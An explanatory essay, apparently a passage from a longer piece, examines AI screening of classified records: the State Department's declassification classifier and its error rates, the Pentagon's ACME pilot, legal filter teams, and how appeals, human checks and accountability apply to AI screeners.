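Under the order, classified records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency claims an exemption. Agencies therefore try to read all of these records before the deadline to find the parts they still want to protect.

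Governments are running short of people to review their records. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the US State Department's review programme, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the department's reviewers can process at most eight million pages a year, or just over a terabyte. The Obama Presidential Library holds 250 terabytes, although the department wouldn't have to review all of it. The number of diplomatic cables alone will rise from just over 100,000 a year to more than 650,000 by 2030.

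In October 2022 the department began testing machine learning. Its data scientists trained a classifier on human reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then compared its predictions for cables from 1997 with human reviewers' decisions. Souza and colleagues had used similar methods to predict the original markings on 1970s cables, but the department was predicting whether a cable still needed protection 25 years later.

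For the 1998 cables, reviewers first judged a sample by hand. The data scientists retrained the model on those decisions because new topics had come up in 1998 and some old ones had become more or less sensitive. The model then processed 121,536 cables in 20 minutes, a job that had previously taken reviewers a year. A person reviewed the cables that the model could not classify with confidence.

On the 1997 cables, the model's decisions were right 99.29% of the time when it chose release and 81.43% when it chose continued secrecy. The last column of this table applies those error rates to 1998:

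| Model's verdict | Cables | Share of the total | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 72,891 | 60.0% | about 518 |
| Keep secret | 1,427 | 1.2% | about 265 |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 38.9% | not applicable |

So the model would have marked about 518 cables for release that still needed protection:

72,891 × (1 − 0.9929) ≈ 518

This is an estimate of its mistakes before any human checks, not of secrets that the department published.

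The 99.29% is less impressive than it sounds, because so few cables needed protection. At these rates, about 1,680 of the 74,318 cables that the model decided on were sensitive. It would have correctly withheld 1,162 of these and released the other 518, or 31%. A program that marked every cable for release would have been right 97.7% of the time.

A single accuracy figure does not show this. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* quotes an official who put the tool's accuracy at 97%. That figure also measures only how often the model agreed with human reviewers, and Charlston admits that the software has revealed inconsistencies and errors in the reviewers' own decisions.

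Human reviewers confirm every decision to keep a cable secret and see every cable close to the threshold. Charlston says that they were also confirming the model's other results, much as they check one another's work. But the programme cut labour by more than 60%, and Charlston credits the department with a willingness "to surrender some direct human oversight". Reviewers probably didn't reread most of the 72,891 cables, so the model's mistakes were most likely to get through when it marked a cable for release with high confidence.

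Checking a sample would not fix this. A random 1,000 of the cables marked for release would contain about seven mistakes. Finding them would give a rough estimate of the error rate but leave the other 511 mistakes in place.

The undecided cables are encouraging. Many were ambiguous enough that experts might disagree about them, and others contained another agency's secrets, which the department has to refer to that agency. A model that leaves nearly 40% of the work to people is less convenient than one that decides every case, but much safer. The rules on referrals also keep changing. In *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office announced new guidance in July 2026 on what other agencies' reviewers should send to the State Department. A model trained on older referrals would not reflect this guidance.

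By June 2024 the AI had reviewed 450,000 cables and left people with 80% less to review, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still labelled new training examples, checked quality, decided the uncertain cases and watched for new topics. The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* says the department's pilots declassified more than 78,000 cables. This number is smaller because it counts only the cables that were declassified, not all those the model reviewed.

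The department doesn't appear to have published newer figures. It used to report on its declassification work to a committee of outside historians and other experts, but PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) reports that the committee would not hold its September and December 2025 meetings.

Other records will be harder to screen than cables, which have a consistent format and came with years of human decisions to learn from. Emails and their attachments are much less orderly, and the office firm's files are more like them than like cables. A June presentation to the Public Interest Declassification Board (2024), which advises the president, separated exemptions that software might predict from those that depend on context. It concluded that some exemptions "will always require human review", with software helping the reviewer find the context.

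### The Pentagon's ACME pilot

The State Department's model helps decide when information can stop being secret, and the Pentagon now wants AI to help manage secrets from the start. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October. He ordered that the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force, be deployed on a small scale within six months, and he put the Air Force's top civilian official in charge of the pilot. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions.

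The case for using AI is that people do the job badly and slowly. Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for wrong markings, data trapped in separate systems and delays in telling the public things it could know. According to an Air Force notice in August, hundreds of officials with original classification authority work with antiquated programs, resulting in outdated documents, frequent mistakes and too much secrecy. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take more than 17 years to review at the State Department's rate of eight million pages a year.

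According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force wants to automate classification because the manual system slows data sharing in joint operations. It intends the automated system, ACME, to cover the whole process under Executive Order 13526, from first marking to declassification.

It isn't clear how much ACME will decide. A "reference" could be a searchable collection of decisions that officials have made, like one large classification guide. Staff could look up a fact instead of relying on an old document, and the software could point out contradictions between guides. But the tools could also propose original classification decisions, a responsibility that Lawrence describes as historically reserved for designated officials. The order defines an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing", so under its present wording a person would still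 have to make each decision. If that person approves hundreds of proposals a day without much thought, the model will in practice decide what is classified.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to be a serious worry. Too much secrecy also does harm, for instance when allies don't get information they need in time. But an automated system can make mistakes faster, and an adversary might obtain a wrongly shared document through an ally with weaker computer security. At the State Department's release error rate, about 7,100 of every million documents marked for release would be marked wrongly.

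Wallin's other worry is aggregation. If the system declassifies more documents, an adversary has more information to combine, and the software would have to compare each new document with everything the government has already released. Wallin also questioned whether the pilot was long enough.

A single shared reference adds a further risk, because a mistake in it affects every document that relies on it. When hundreds of officials keep separate guides, the guides contradict one another, but a mistake in one affects only the people who use it. A shared reference would also be worth stealing, like any screener's list of secrets.

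Little information has come out since the announcement. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026) reports that the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed what it had learned from a briefing in which the Air Force took part, but gives no details. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the rollout was under way. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published any error rates, and it did not immediately answer when DefenseScoop, the news site that reported the memo, asked which AI models the pilot would use.

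Faster screening may not make governments more open. The US government also plans to use AI to help redact documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warns that this might lead it to withhold even more. A cautious threshold could easily have that effect, since nearly a fifth of the State Department model's decisions to withhold were wrong.

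### Filter teams

Prosecutors face a similar problem when investigators search a lawyer's office. The seized files may include evidence of a crime and confidential communications between lawyers and clients, which the law protects as privileged. Prosecutors are not allowed to read the privileged communications, so someone else has to find them.

One solution is a filter team, a group of government lawyers and agents who don't work on the case. They read the seized files, remove the privileged ones and give the prosecutors the rest. The team has the same role as a quarantined model, except that its members work for the same government as the prosecutors.

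In 2019 a Baltimore law firm challenged this arrangement. Quimbee's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* explains that investigators suspected one of the firm's partners of helping a client launder money and obstruct their investigation. Before the search, the government asked a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, to approve a filter team of prosecutors and other federal employees. The judge approved it without hearing from the firm. Investigators then seized many documents, and a district court refused to stop the team from reading them.

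The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, sided with the firm in an opinion by Judge King (2019). Georgetown Law's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* lists three objections: the magistrate judge had given a court's job to the executive branch, had approved the team before the firm could object, and had disregarded basic principles that protect the lawyer-client relationship. The court held that the magistrate judge or a court-appointed special master should have reviewed the documents instead of the team.

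The court objected mainly to who did the reading. Morrison Foerster (2021) quotes it as calling the resolution of disputed privilege claims "a judicial function", which a court can't hand to the executive branch, especially when the executive has an interest in the dispute. A perfect wall between the filter team and the prosecutors wouldn't have answered this objection, because someone working for one side would still have decided doubtful cases without the firm having a say.

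In the Baltimore case, the court chose a reader without a stake in the outcome. A judge could safely read the documents, and the firm wanted to keep them from the government. In *Reynolds*, by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed the government to keep military secrets even from a judge.

The ruling didn't settle the matter nationwide. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) wrote that the ruling cast doubt on filter teams altogether and that other courts had since considered the question.

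### Which practices suit AI

Keeping the screener separate from the agent suits AI very well, because a firm can erase what a model has read, whereas a prosecutor on a filter team will remember a privileged letter. But the Baltimore ruling shows why it matters who controls the screener. If a customer's AI auditor asks for the firm's sales records, the head of sales shouldn't set the screener's threshold. The customer and the firm could agree on an outside operator and on the rules before the screener opens any files.

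Written guides suit AI too, and they are easier to correct than a model trained on past decisions, such as the State Department's. An official can read a guide, find a bad line and change it. Correcting the State Department's model means collecting new human decisions and training it again. The model also learns whatever mistakes the old reviewers made. The office firm could write a guide saying that individual salaries are confidential and published pay scales are not, and have a model apply it to each file.

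Appeals can correct a rule as well as a single decision, which can prevent many later mistakes. Under the order, people who are entitled to see classified information may challenge its status, and agencies may not punish them for it. Members of the public can ask for a review of a particular document. An interagency panel, whose members need clearances, hears the final appeals. The Information Security Oversight Office says that the panel's rulings on declassification bind the whole government unless the president overturns them, and that agencies must build them into their guides.

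However, the panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. An AI could review a file again in seconds, but the same model would probably repeat its mistake, so the firm should send appeals to a person or at least to a different system.

Appeals also work only for people who know there is something to appeal. Somebody who asks the government to review a document has to describe it well enough for officials to find it. An employee whose assistant silently leaves out a file can't do this. Telling the employee about the file might reveal the secret, as refusals can. Instead of waiting for appeals, the firm could have a cleared person regularly check a sample of what the screener has withheld.

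Human checks also suit AI, but they don't really make an official responsible for each verdict. The State Department's model processed about 100 cables a second, far faster than anyone could read them. A named person can still take responsibility for the threshold, the sample size and the decision to use the model. The firm would need to record who that person is, because otherwise everyone involved could blame the software after a leak.

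### What depends on people being answerable

Much of the order relies on penalties. Officials and contractors who negligently disclose secrets can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or dismissal. The same penalties apply to those who knowingly or negligently classify something against the rules. Anyone who shows a pattern of mistakes must lose the power to classify.

A firm can stop using a model, but it can't reprimand it or stop its pay. A model could produce a nondisclosure agreement and a signature, but it would lose nothing by breaking the agreement. Engineers can penalise both kinds of mistake in training, which may change a model's behaviour more reliably than threats change an official's. Training still leaves nobody to explain a decision or compensate the person it harmed, so responsibility has to stay with whoever chose the model and gave it access.

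The order's penalties haven't stopped officials from classifying too much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls the problem "rampant". Officials presumably expect more trouble from a leak than from an unnecessary "Secret" stamp. A model has no career to protect, so it might apply the standards more evenly if its training examples didn't come from the same cautious officials.

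The order's emergency rule is the clearest example of why some decisions should stay with people. During an imminent threat to life, an agency head or a designated official may disclose classified information to someone who has no clearance, but must disclose as little as possible and promptly report it to the agency that produced the information. An assistant with the same power would be easy to exploit, since anyone could invent an emergency. An official can call to check the story and will have to justify the decision afterward.
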